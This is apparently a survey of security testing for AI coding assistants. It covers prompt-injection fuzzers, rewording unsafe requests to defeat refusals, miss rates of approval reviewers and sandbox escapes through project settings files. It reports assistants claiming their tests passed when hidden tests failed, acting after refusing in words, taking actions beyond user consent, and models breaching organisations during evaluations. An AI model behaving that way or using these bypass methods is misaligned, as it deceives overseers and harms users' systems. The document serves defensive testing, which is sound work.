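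The experiment also shows how a weak test can make a defence look strong. One defence repeats the user's request to the model after every tool call. On about a third of the tasks, it cut the black-box fuzzer's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. Another defence, which let the assistant use only the tools a task needed, cut VeriGrey's rate to 17.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a real coding assistant, Google's Gemini CLI. They gave it one bug to fix, in a container that they discarded after each run, and defined ten goals for an attacker. VeriGrey achieved nine and the black-box fuzzer six. The difference came from the five harder goals, which required actions outside the project folder. VeriGrey achieved four of these and the black-box fuzzer one. Many of Gemini CLI's file tools were restricted to the project folder, but its command line was not.

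This is weak evidence that VeriGrey is the better fuzzer. Because of the cost, each fuzzer had only 50 runs for each group of five goals, or about ten per goal. Their results differed on only three goals, and if the fuzzers were equally good, all three would still favour the same fuzzer a quarter of the time. Chance clearly played a part, since the black-box fuzzer achieved one goal when the researchers restricted Gemini CLI to the tools it needed, but missed it without the restriction.

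The study is evidence that Gemini CLI's model could be misled, but it reveals little about the approval prompts because the researchers had allowed all actions in advance.

### What fuzzing misses

Some flaws appear only after several steps. Suppose a flaw requires three particular actions in the right order, and the fuzzer can choose from 20 actions at each step. Only one sequence in 8,000 triggers the flaw. A fuzzer can run that many sequences through a validator quickly, but 50 random runs of a whole assistant would have about a 0.6% chance of triggering it. Feedback improves the odds only if the first correct step produces visibly new behaviour.

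Other flaws depend on the state of the machine. ParseGap restores the project folder before each run, which makes results repeatable but hides any flaw that needs files left over from an earlier command. Li also excluded 315 of the original 3,000 mutated commands because they had no forbidden effect in the test container. Some of those commands might have a forbidden effect on a machine with different files or settings.

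An oracle can also miss harm. ParseGap doesn't count reading files outside the project as a violation, so a command that displays a private key would pass. VeriGrey checks only whether the assistant achieved a specific goal. The one Gemini CLI goal that neither fuzzer achieved was to install a task that would regularly download and run a program. In one attempt, the assistant downloaded and ran the attacker's program but didn't schedule it to run again, so the test counted the attack as a failure.

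Cost limits how often anyone can repeat such tests. The main AgentDojo comparison allowed up to 58,200 runs of the assistant, while ShellPlan could check that many commands in about two seconds. Even a long campaign that finds nothing only puts a statistical limit on what remains undiscovered.

Results for a whole assistant apply only to the model that was tested. In one of Li's prompt-injection tests, Roo Code used the same validator with both models, but the attack achieved its intended effect in all five trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and in one of five with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant, with ten malicious add-ons. After VeriGrey rewrote the add-ons, all ten worked against Kimi K2.5, nine against Claude Opus 4.6 and eight against GPT-5.2. A flaw in the validator, however, remains until someone changes its code, even if a more cautious model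 makes it harder to exploit.

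## Controlled experiments that judge actions instead of answers

When a tester asks an assistant for something it should refuse, its reply may not match what it does on the machine. The model may write that it can't help after its tool call has already run, or it may agree and then fail to carry out the request. Experiments on whole assistants therefore have to measure refusals and forbidden actions separately.

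### Words, attempts and effects

| | Forbidden effect occurs | No forbidden effect |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses in words | Unsafe, although the transcript looks safe | Safe |
| The assistant agrees | Unsafe | Unclear: a guardrail may have stopped the action, or the model may have been unable to do it |

A tester who reads only the replies counts the whole top row as safe and the whole bottom row as unsafe. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models write in a chat with what they do when they have tools. In the worst case, a model's actions differed from its chat replies on 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that issued a tool call and then refused the request in words. This happened at an overall rate of 33.6% across seven models. Those calls only retrieved information, but if such a call deleted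 a file, the refusal would come too late.

An assistant's closing report is also unreliable. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave Codex 36 programming steps and checked the results with tests hidden from Codex. In its final message, Codex said every time that its own tests had passed, but in 11 steps its code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

Checking file changes alone is not enough either. In one run of the same study, a gate in front of a simulated service blocked a destructive request from the assistant OpenCode seven times. The service's log did not record these attempts, so a tester who checked only the service would have found no problem and wrongly concluded that the model had been cautious.

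The experiment also has to measure whether the assistant did its legitimate work, because an assistant that does nothing passes every safety test. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one oracle to check whether the attack took effect and another to check whether the developer's task was completed. In its tests, read-only modes cut successful attacks from 8.3% to 0.8%, but task completion fell by 34 percentage points.

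### Unsafe requests presented as routine work

In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how well a refusal predicts what an assistant will do. They took unsafe operations from RedCode-Exec, an existing collection of 25 scenarios with 30 operations each. Some inputs were code for the assistant to run ("code inputs"), and others described the operation in ordinary language ("text inputs"). With only black-box access, they tested Codex, Claude Code and 12 combinations of a model with one of three open frameworks.

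Each test began with a direct request for the unsafe operation. The researchers then had a second language model present the same operation as routine engineering work and revise the request after each unsuccessful attempt, in up to two rounds of up to four versions each. Every run started in a fresh container. An oracle checked the tool calls, execution traces and file changes against a condition the researchers had set in advance for that operation. The model that wrote the requests had no part in the verdict. Each operation was classified as refused, carried out, or accepted but not achieved.

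The table gives the share of operations that each assistant carried out.

| Assistant and model | Code, asked directly | Code, as routine work | Text, asked directly | Text, as routine work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 60% | 94% | 38% | 90% |
| ReAct, GPT-4.1 | 76% | 90% | 46% | 74% |
| ReAct, GPT-5.1 | 84% | 84% | 12% | 40% |
| ReAct, DeepSeek-V3 | 74% | 92% | 51% | 87% |
| ReAct, DeepSeek-Coder | 34% | 53% | 61% | 66% |
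| OpenCodeInterpreter, DeepSeek 6.7B | 14% | 69% | 17% | 29% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeLlama 7B | 6% | 62% | 23% | 27% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeLlama 13B | 13% | 59% | 16% | 30% |
| CodeAct, GPT-4o | 23% | 45% | 8% | 40% |
| CodeAct, GPT-4.1 | 14% | 80% | 3% | 43% |
| CodeAct, GPT-5.1 | 59% | 72% | 24% | 40% |
| CodeAct, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 83% | 38% | 68% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 | 80% | 97% | 80% | 100% |
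| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 92% | 61% | 87% |

A low execution rate doesn't always mean that an assistant is careful. When asked directly, OpenCodeInterpreter with CodeLlama 7B carried out 6% of the code operations, refused 32%, and accepted the other 62% but failed to complete them. The rate also depends on the framework. GPT-4.1 carried out 76% of the direct code requests in ReAct and 14% in CodeAct.

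### What the headline percentages count

Ge and colleagues report verified unsafe execution rates of 73.61% for code and 53.93% for text, and refusal rates of 44.36% for code and 28.02% for text. The two code figures add up to about 118%, so they can't be shares of the same operations under the same condition. According to the paper, the refusal rates are for the direct requests and the execution rates are for the reworded ones, which would explain the sum.

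But the paper's results by model show that 44.36% and 28.02% are not refusal rates at all. They are the average shares of operations that the assistants carried out when asked directly. The averages cover the 12 open combinations and leave out Codex and Claude Code. Recalculated from the individual results, they are:

| Outcome | Code, asked directly | Code, as routine work | Text, asked directly | Text, as routine work |
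|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 33.8% | 3.8% | 52.3% | 9.6% |
| Accepted but not achieved | 22.1% | 22.6% | 19.7% | 37.5% |
| Carried out | 44.4% | 73.6% | 28.0% | 52.9% |

(The first column adds up to slightly more than 100% because one of the published rows does. The last figure is a point below the published 53.93%, which looks like a slip.)

The 29-point gap the paper reports for code is therefore the increase in unsafe execution after rewording, not the difference between refusing and acting. The main conclusion still holds, since refusals nearly disappeared and unsafe actions became much more common. The correction also makes the starting point look worse, because the assistants carried out 44% of the unsafe code operations even before the requests were reworded.

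The paper's description of its method excludes operations that the assistant carried out when asked directly, because rewording can't have caused those successes, but the published percentages include them. Of every 100 code operations, about 44 succeeded directly and 74 succeeded in the end, so at least 29 of the final successes must come from the other 56. Excluding the direct successes therefore gives a rate of at least 53% for code and, by the same calculation, at least 35% for text. The exact rates could be higher, because an operation that succeeded directly may have failed after rewording. Calculating the exact rates would require the results for each operation.

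The published counts for Codex allow a closer estimate of how often rewording overcame a refusal. On code inputs, Codex refused 98 operations when asked directly. After rewording, 551 operations succeeded, or 96.67% of the total, so the total was 570 and 19 never succeeded. Even if all 19 were among the 98 it first refused, Codex carried out the other 79 after rewording. Claude Code's percentages for code inputs fit a sample of only 53 operations, or a multiple of 53, so its figures may be much less certain.

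Part of the increase could come from extra attempts, since the direct request got only one. If a model complied at random with 20% of repeated requests, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 83% of the time without any change in wording. However, repetition alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers gave three older methods of getting around refusals the same number of attempts, and their gains were small, unstable or negative.

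The experiment mainly tests trained refusals. The request comes from the user, so there is no prompt injection, and the definition of unsafe comes from the collection, not the vendor's policy. Some scenarios, such as listing files or calculating tax, could look ordinary to any assistant. Newer models have since replaced the ones Ge and colleagues tested in Codex and Claude Code.

### Error rates of models that approve actions

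When a model's own refusal fails, an automatic reviewer may still stop the action. Zhu and colleagues measured what happens without one. Across six assistants running the same model, settings that skip approval prompts raised successful attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%. (They call this "auto-approve", but no second model reviews the actions.)

Anthropic and OpenAI have published how often their reviewing models miss dangerous actions in several test sets:

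| Reviewer | Test set | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's repairs | 7% |
| Codex's reviewer | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
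| Codex's reviewer | Synthetic prompt injections, three categories of attack | 0.7% |
| Codex's reviewer | Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | 9.8% |
| Codex's reviewer | MonitoringBench, hard version | 3.9% |

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The two rows on prompt injection differ only in which attacks they include. Trębacz and colleagues put the lower figure in their main results and the higher one in a footnote, explaining that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they were not serious enough. MonitoringBench leniently counts a session as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any of its actions, even if a harmful one had already gone through.

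All these rates also depend on which actions reach the reviewer, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* acknowledges. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and are never reviewed. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. The reviewer's detection rates don't measure harm done inside the sandbox, such as deleting the developer's unsaved work.

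For false blocks, OpenAI reports that its reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. Since users approve nearly everything, this figure measures agreement with users more than correct decisions.

Permission is difficult to test. A file comparison can show that an action deleted a branch, but not whether the user agreed to it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked the assistant to overwrite the project's history. People have to label such cases for the test set, and even careful people may disagree.

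The two reviewers also receive different evidence. According to OpenAI, its reviewer usually reads tool outputs and can occasionally look up missing context, so text planted in a file can reach it directly. Anthropic's reviewer receives no tool outputs, so it can't check whether an assistant looked up or made up the name of the job it is trying to cancel. A test set designed around one reviewer's weakness could easily miss the other's.

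### Independent tests of auto mode

Outsiders have measured much higher error rates on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 scenarios in which the user's instructions were ambiguous. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, took 253 actions. Auto mode let through 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate ones.

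This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The test counts every excessive action, including those that skip the reviewing model by design, such as edits inside the project. Among the 160 actions of the kind that do go to the reviewing model, auto mode still missed 70.3% of the excessive ones. The difference between 70.3% and 17% probably comes from the scenarios, which target judgements about consent, the weak point Anthropic identifies. A Claude model judged the actions, with human checks, so the count is somewhat uncertain.

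*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different weakness with 102 tasks in which the user asks for an ordinary command, but the program it runs also destroys a file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, so a reviewer that sees only the text of the request and command cannot tell the two apart.

| Approval system | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
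|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| The researchers' reviewer, with the conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same reviewer, with the command's observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The last row is the researchers' own system, Caper. It runs the command in a restorable copy of the working environment, reports what changed to a reviewing model, and then keeps or undoes the result. Without that report, the reviewer could prevent harm only by also blocking most of the harmless twins.

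Wu and colleagues ran Anthropic's auto mode with another company's model as the assistant and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so the figures describe Anthropic's design, not the product it sells. On 682 tasks from the existing SABER collection, the same set-up allowed harm in 14.8%, compared with 19.7% without any approval and 6.7% for Caper. The researchers left Codex out because its reviewer would never have seen most of the harmful actions, which stay inside the workspace.

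### Fixed and adaptive test sets

A fixed test set contains the same cases every time, while an adaptive tester uses each result to choose the next attempt, as VeriGrey does when it rewrites prompt injections.

Fixed sets are good for comparing versions because both versions face the same cases, and only the cases on which they differ matter. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers did not, and the testers blocked six that auto mode did not, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Such comparisons can also expose new errors that an average would hide. In Apollo's retest, the repaired auto mode missed a few attacks that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of attacks, and the repaired one still missed half of those and 2% of the rest, its miss rate would be 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or about 7.8%, and more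 than a fifth of its misses would be new.

Trajectory Labs' 72 prompt-injection scenarios are also a fixed set. They are more informative about Codex than about auto mode, which had almost no attacks left to stop. With approval and sandbox both off, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 137 of 720 runs (19.03%), compared with 42 of 720 (5.83%) in the mode with automatic review. The sandbox and the reviewer both contributed to that reduction.

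Auto mode had a perfect score in 720 runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 0.4% if the runs are independent, or 4% if each of the 72 scenarios counts only once. Both bounds apply only to the kinds of attack tested. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results, whereas a real attacker would tune them to the current model. The test also left out the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

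In July 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that malicious material in third-party code could get both Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with automatic review to run an attacker's program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. The researchers informed both companies, although they said neither company's disclosure policy covers such findings. The attack worked on Claude Sonnet 5, one of the three models with a perfect score in Trajectory Labs' test. The demonstration used Claude Code versions up to 2.1.199 and the test used 2.1.205, so an update might in principle explain the different results, but a new kind of attack is enough to explain them.

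Test results can depend on how a prompt is worded. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites measurements in which Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when only the phrasing changed. Testing with a fixed set of prompts in the first phrasing would not have revealed the problem.

Ge and colleagues measured the value of adapting by switching off the feedback in one of their configurations, ReAct with GPT-4o on code inputs:

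| Condition | Refused | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 38.27% | 60.40% |
| As routine work, without feedback | 7.60% | 61.07% |
| As routine work, with feedback | 0.00% | 93.70% |

Rewording without feedback removed most of the refusals but barely changed what the assistant did. Unsafe execution rose by 33 points when feedback was included. Part of that rise may again come from the extra attempts, but an attacker can make extra attempts too.

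An adaptive test finds only what the tester's method can reach within the allowed number of attempts, so a report should state that number and give the success rate after the first and last attempts. Neither of the collections that Wu and colleagues used includes an attacker who adapts to Caper, for example with a program that behaves well during the trial run. Caper's 7.8% is therefore also a score on a fixed set, and nobody yet knows how much higher it would be against someone trying to defeat it.

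## Sandbox testing

A tester can use a sandbox to limit the damage from a test, or can test the sandbox itself. Ge and colleagues ran unsafe operations in fresh containers to see what the assistants would do, and relied on the containers to limit the damage. To find out whether a sandbox works, a tester has to try to reach something it protects. This requires a second, stronger boundary around the sandbox, because a successful attempt is a real escape.

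A tester can check the sandbox without the model by running a fixed program under the same limits. The result then doesn't depend on whether the model attempts a restricted action.

### Preparing the test machine

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, so a tester should verify the test environment before starting an assistant in it.

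The outer boundary can be a disposable virtual machine that shares no folders, accounts or background services with the tester's computer. The assistant usually has to contact the vendor's servers, where the model runs, so the tester can't disconnect the network. A firewall outside the virtual machine can allow connections only to those servers and to a web server the tester owns. The key for the vendor's service is then the only real credential in the test. It should belong to a separate account with a low spending limit, and the tester should cancel it afterwards.

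Each run starts from the same saved image of the machine, so files left over from one run can't affect the next. The tester puts marker files in places the assistant should not reach. Each one looks valuable, like a list of passwords, but contains only a random string generated for that run. If the string turns up in the network traffic or the session's log, some program has read the file. Even if it doesn't, the contents may have left the machine in compressed or encrypted form.

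A few lines of code can compare the files before and after a run:

```python
from hashlib import sha256
from pathlib import Path

def snapshot(folder):
    return {path: sha256(path.read_bytes()).hexdigest()
            for path in Path(folder).rglob("*") if path.is_file()}

before = snapshot("/home/ana")
run_test()
after = snapshot("/home/ana")
changed = {path for path in before.keys() | after.keys()
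           if before.get(path) != after.get(path)}
```

SHA-256 is a standard function that calculates a short fingerprint of a file's contents. The last statement collects every file that appeared, disappeared or changed. It misses files that a program only read, or created and deleted during the run. The comparison should run outside the sandbox, where the program under test can't interfere with it. The network log belongs outside too, and it should include refused connections.

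Before the real test, the tester tries one action the policy permits, such as writing a file in the project folder, and one it plainly forbids, such as writing a file just outside that folder.

| Permitted action | Forbidden action | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Blocked | The sandbox is on, and the test can begin |
| Works | Works | The sandbox is off or has the wrong settings |
| Fails | Blocked | The set-up blocks everything, so a block is no evidence of a working policy |
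| Fails | Works | The tester has misread the policy, or the set-up is broken |

The forbidden action should succeed on the same image without the sandbox. If it fails there too, something else, such as ordinary file permissions, may be blocking it.

A missing sandbox is easy to overlook. On GitLab's Duo Agent Platform, which can run assistants as automated jobs, the sandbox starts only if the job's image contains the sandbox software and the job has certain system rights. If either is missing, the job by default runs unprotected and logs a warning. GitLab describes how to check the sandbox's rules with a job that prints the evidence. Since version 19.6, administrators can make unprotected jobs fail, although GitLab can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own image or set-up script. According to the Japanese edition of GitLab's guide, the set-up script runs before the sandbox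 starts and can read the job's access tokens, so a tester who checks only the assistant's commands would miss this access.

### Operating-system limits, containers and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every program's requests to open files, start other programs and make network connections. Operating-system limits are rules that make the kernel refuse some of these requests. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the host's kernel still handles the program's requests. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware.

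| | Operating-system limits | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The host's | The host's | Its own |
| Files a program can see | The host's files, except where a rule hides or blocks them | Its own, plus any folders the user attaches | Its own, plus any folders the user attaches |
| Typical weak points | A missing rule, or a flaw in the kernel | An attached folder or service, or a flaw in the kernel | An attached folder or service, or a flaw in the virtualisation software |

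The tester has to know which actions the sandbox covers. Penligent, a security vendor, cites Anthropic's documentation to explain that in Claude Code, the operating system's limits apply to shell commands and the programs they start, while the built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules. A tester who asks Claude Code to edit a forbidden file may therefore be testing the permission rules rather than the sandbox.

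Docker, best known for containers, now recommends small virtual machines for coding assistants. Its president, Mark Cavage, argues in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* that containers are designed for software that doesn't change while it runs, whereas an assistant immediately starts installing packages and modifying files. He calls a container a "process jail" and wants a larger boundary. Docker has a commercial interest because it sells the alternative, Docker Sandboxes, but giving the assistant its own kernel does remove an important target for attackers, since containers share the host's kernel.

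The sandbox and the host still share some things. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese summary of an article by Docker, lists them. By default, the project folder inside the virtual machine is the live folder on the host, so a harmful build script written in the sandbox also appears on the host. Supported assistants share a store of skills (reusable instructions), so one sandbox can influence another. A program in the sandbox can't copy the developer's SSH key, which gives access to remote machines, but it can use the key while the sandbox is running.

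Three flaws that Docker has since acknowledged also concern the rules around the virtual machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes a list of approved destinations that covered web traffic but not DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. In OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), a block on another type of network traffic disappeared after a restart. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a host folder that stayed writable although the user had attached it as read-only. All three have a medium severity score of 5.7. To catch such flaws, a tester has to try each type of traffic separately, attempt to write to every read-only folder, and repeat the tests after a restart.

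### Pillar Security's seven findings

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's survey had listed 13 sandbox findings when the company Pillar Security published seven more in July 2026. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report that the assistant rarely had to break the sandbox directly. It usually wrote a file that the sandbox permitted, and a program outside the sandbox later acted on it. The findings cover four products from three vendors and have four general causes.

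| Product | General cause | What the guardrail failed to cover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Incomplete denylist | Features of macOS that can start programs outside the sandbox | Google lowered the severity |
| Cursor | Project settings that act as code | The project's own copy of Python, which an editor extension ran | Fixed |
| Cursor | Project settings that act as code | Git settings that a path rule did not recognise | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
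| Cursor | Project settings that act as code | Hooks, which run commands at set moments | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | Project settings that act as code | Tasks that the editor ran later | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex | Command trusted by name | Options and side effects of a Git command that normally only displays data | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Privileged service outside the sandbox | Docker's background service | Fixed |

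Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed every operation except those on a list. A validator that forbids only the options its author thought of has the same design error. Cohen and colleagues recommend that a sandbox forbid everything by default.

Four of the seven findings involve project settings files. Developers have long used these files to tell an editor how to build, test or check a project, and some name programs for the editor to start. If a sandboxed assistant can change the files and an editor outside the sandbox acts on them, the assistant can indirectly run programs on the host. Vendors can make the files read-only, as Codex does with its own settings, or require approval before the assistant changes them. Both fixes depend on a list of dangerous files, which can be incomplete, like any denylist. Cohen and colleagues also suggest running the editor's helper programs under the same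 limits as the assistant where possible. This fix is better in principle because it covers even settings files that nobody thought to list, but some helpers need more access than the assistant should have.

The Codex finding concerns the validator more than the sandbox. OpenAI paid a bounty for it as a high-severity flaw. Cohen and colleagues recommend that a validator consider a command's options, the folder it runs in and the settings it will use.

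The Docker finding affected three products because all three let the assistant contact Docker's background service. That service has wide rights on the host, so the assistant can have it do work that the sandbox forbids. The remedy is to block access to such services unless a task needs them. Cohen and colleagues give the finding a single status, "fixed", without separate details for each product.

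A tester who watches only the assistant's own processes and the files outside the project would see nothing wrong at the end of most of these runs, so the test has to continue after the assistant stops. The tester opens the project in the usual editor on the disposable machine, lets the extensions load, and records every program that starts.

Google classed both Antigravity findings as "Other valid security vulnerabilities" and lowered their severity because they were hard to exploit. An attacker would need to deceive the developer, or the developer would have to trust a repository containing a prompt injection. Google did not fix them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites the news site Neowin.

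A severity rating can reasonably reflect how hard a flaw is to exploit, and a flaw that anyone could exploit over the internet would deserve a higher rating. But even a trustworthy repository can contain text from strangers, such as bug reports and third-party code, so users who trust it aren't necessarily careless. One of the flaws also bypassed Secure Mode, which people presumably turn on to protect themselves from this kind of content. The lower rating may be defensible, but it is a poor reason to leave the flaws unrepaired.

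Pillar sells a product that monitors how assistants pass files to other programs, so it benefits from the conclusion that sandboxes are not enough. But the vendors' fixes support most of the individual findings. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* also notes that Cymulate had described a similar pattern earlier in the year.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

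Docker Sandboxes keeps a developer's keys for services such as GitHub and OpenAI on the host, where the assistant can't read them. The assistant sends its requests with a placeholder, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) replaces the placeholder with the real key before forwarding the request. Some assistants come in third-party packages called kits, which specify where the proxy should send each key, and the developer has to approve these destinations once.

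Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the product recorded the approved destinations but did not enforce them. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that the proxy checked only whether the developer had approved the service. A later, malicious version of the kit could therefore send the real key to an attacker without a new prompt. The virtual machine worked as intended, and no program had to escape from it.

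The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0 on November 30, 2026. According to PCQuest, the fix makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations. PCQuest also advises developers to review the kits they have approved and replace any keys that may have leaked. Thirteen services shared the faulty code, but Kennedy tested only one of them. Nobody had reported an attack by December 1.

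Kennedy used a dummy key and a server on his own machine, so he could prove the leak without exposing a real account. He judged the result by what the server received. Docker's log recorded an allowed connection but did not show that the proxy had added a key. A tester who relied on that log would have missed the flaw, as would one who tested the first version of a kit but not its updates.

Kennedy first scored the flaw 9.3 (critical) under CVSS 3.1, then corrected this to 8.2 (high) because the developer has to fetch the malicious kit. Under CVSS 4.0, he scores it 6.9 and Docker scores it 5.6, both medium. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) also lists Docker's score. The difference depends on whether the score includes harm to the account behind the stolen key. Developers deciding how urgently to upgrade should include that harm, since the feature is meant to protect the account.

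Amazon had a related problem in Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes a validation error that let attackers run commands inside the sandbox, where they could read temporary credentials for other Amazon services. The commands again stayed inside the virtual machine. Amazon replaced an incomplete denylist with a stricter rule, but researchers at the security company BeyondTrust got past that rule too, and Amazon issued a second fix. BeyondTrust advises customers to give the sandbox credentials only if the code inside needs them, and to restrict those credentials tightly.

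### Removing one permission at a time

A developer has to know which permissions a task needs to restrict them tightly. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the needed permissions by experiment. It tests code repositories' instruction files, which attackers can use for prompt injection.

A language model first translates the file into a list of permissions, such as reading a certain file or connecting to a certain server. Aletheia runs the assistant in a sandbox that grants all of them and tests the resulting code. Then it repeats the task from the same starting point once for each permission, with only that permission removed. A list of n permissions therefore takes n + 1 runs. The assistant reads the same instructions in every run, so only its ability to carry them out changes.

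In the paper's example, a developer asks the assistant to rename a function, and the instruction file also contains a command to upload an archive to an outside server. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the server. If the renamed function passes its tests even though the sandbox blocks the connection, the task did not need that connection, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

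Let A(C) be the set of actions that the full configuration C allows, and let C₋ₚ be the same configuration without permission p. Aletheia calls p unnecessary for the task if three conditions hold:

1. The code produced under C passes the tests.
2. The code produced under C₋ₚ passes the same tests.
3. A(C₋ₚ) is strictly smaller than A(C).

The third condition excludes removals that change nothing, such as removing permission to read one file when the assistant may still read the whole folder. The tests of success must also be independent of the instruction file. Otherwise, a line in that file could make the upload count as part of the task.

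A failed run doesn't prove that the task needed the missing permission, since the model may have failed for another reason. A developer also can't safely remove all the permissions that Aletheia labels unnecessary. If either of two editing tools is enough for a task, each is unnecessary by itself, but the assistant still needs one of them.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the evaluation and three of 85 harmless ones (3.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 10%). On the harmless files, it averaged 44 seconds and $0.22 per file. Files that request more permissions need more runs and may cost more.

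The perfect detection rate comes from a narrow, easy test. Shi and colleagues used the same renaming task for every file, with one model, GPT-5.5, in an assistant they had built themselves. Renaming a function requires hardly anything an attacker might request, so the score mainly shows that the translation found the requests and the sandbox could withhold them. A legitimate instruction to publish the documentation after each change could also be flagged, because renaming doesn't require that either. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an unnecessary permission does not prove malice and that files need testing on the tasks they are meant for.

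Some attacks also fall outside the definition. If malicious instructions tell the assistant to insert a harmful line into a file it already has to edit, the attack requires no extra permission, so Aletheia has nothing to remove. The method also depends on its sandbox enforcing every restriction, which someone has to test separately.

### Unrecorded effects, delays and real machines

An experiment with decoy keys shows that a test can miss activity it isn't set up to record. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes how Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 software images containing keys for Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic services, along with hidden alarms that would go off if anyone ran an image. In the first round of 100 images, strangers used every Amazon key within 15 minutes, but no alarm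 went off because their programs had searched the files for keys without running the images. With the alarms alone, the researchers would have concluded that nobody had touched the images.

The same experiment shows why the length of a test matters. The OpenAI keys were used briefly after publication, then went unused for weeks. About a month after the last upload, somebody emptied one account in less than a day. A tester who had stopped watching after a week would have recorded only a few harmless-looking requests. Delayed effects on the test machine itself are easier to find because they usually need something stored there, such as a scheduled task or a changed start-up file, which the tester can search for without waiting. A copied key leaves no such trace, so the tester should keep monitoring marker keys after deleting the machine.

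A clean image can lack the software that a flaw depends on. Pillar's Docker finding requires Docker's service to be running, and its Python finding requires an editor extension, so neither would appear on a machine with only the assistant installed. Developers' computers often also run package managers, cloud tools and local databases, any of which may accept requests from inside a sandbox. A tester can prepare a second image with a typical developer's software, extensions and settings, but with invented data and no working credentials. Teams that use several operating systems need such an image for each, because a sandbox that relies on macOS rules on one machine and Linux rules on another can fail on only one of them.

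## How the methods compare and how developers combine them

A developer with limited time has to choose which of these methods to use and in what order. The methods are easier to compare when each is used to test the same hypothetical rule, that the assistant may write only inside the project folder.

### One rule, six methods

Suppose a product has three faults. Its path check compares only the opening characters of paths, like the faulty version of the toy path check, so it treats the neighbouring folder `app-backup` as part of `app`. Its allowlist accepts the invented program `show` with any option, including `--log`, which can write a file anywhere. Its sandbox needs a software package that some computers lack, and on those computers the product logs a warning and runs without a sandbox.

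If a tester asks the assistant about the rule, it will probably state the rule correctly and mention none of the faults, since all three are in software that the model doesn't see. A manual tester who knows the common types of flaw will try a neighbouring folder early and find the first fault within minutes, but has to read the manual for `show` to find the second. A fuzzer that varies file paths also finds the first fault, and it finds the second if the developer gives it a list of each program's options.

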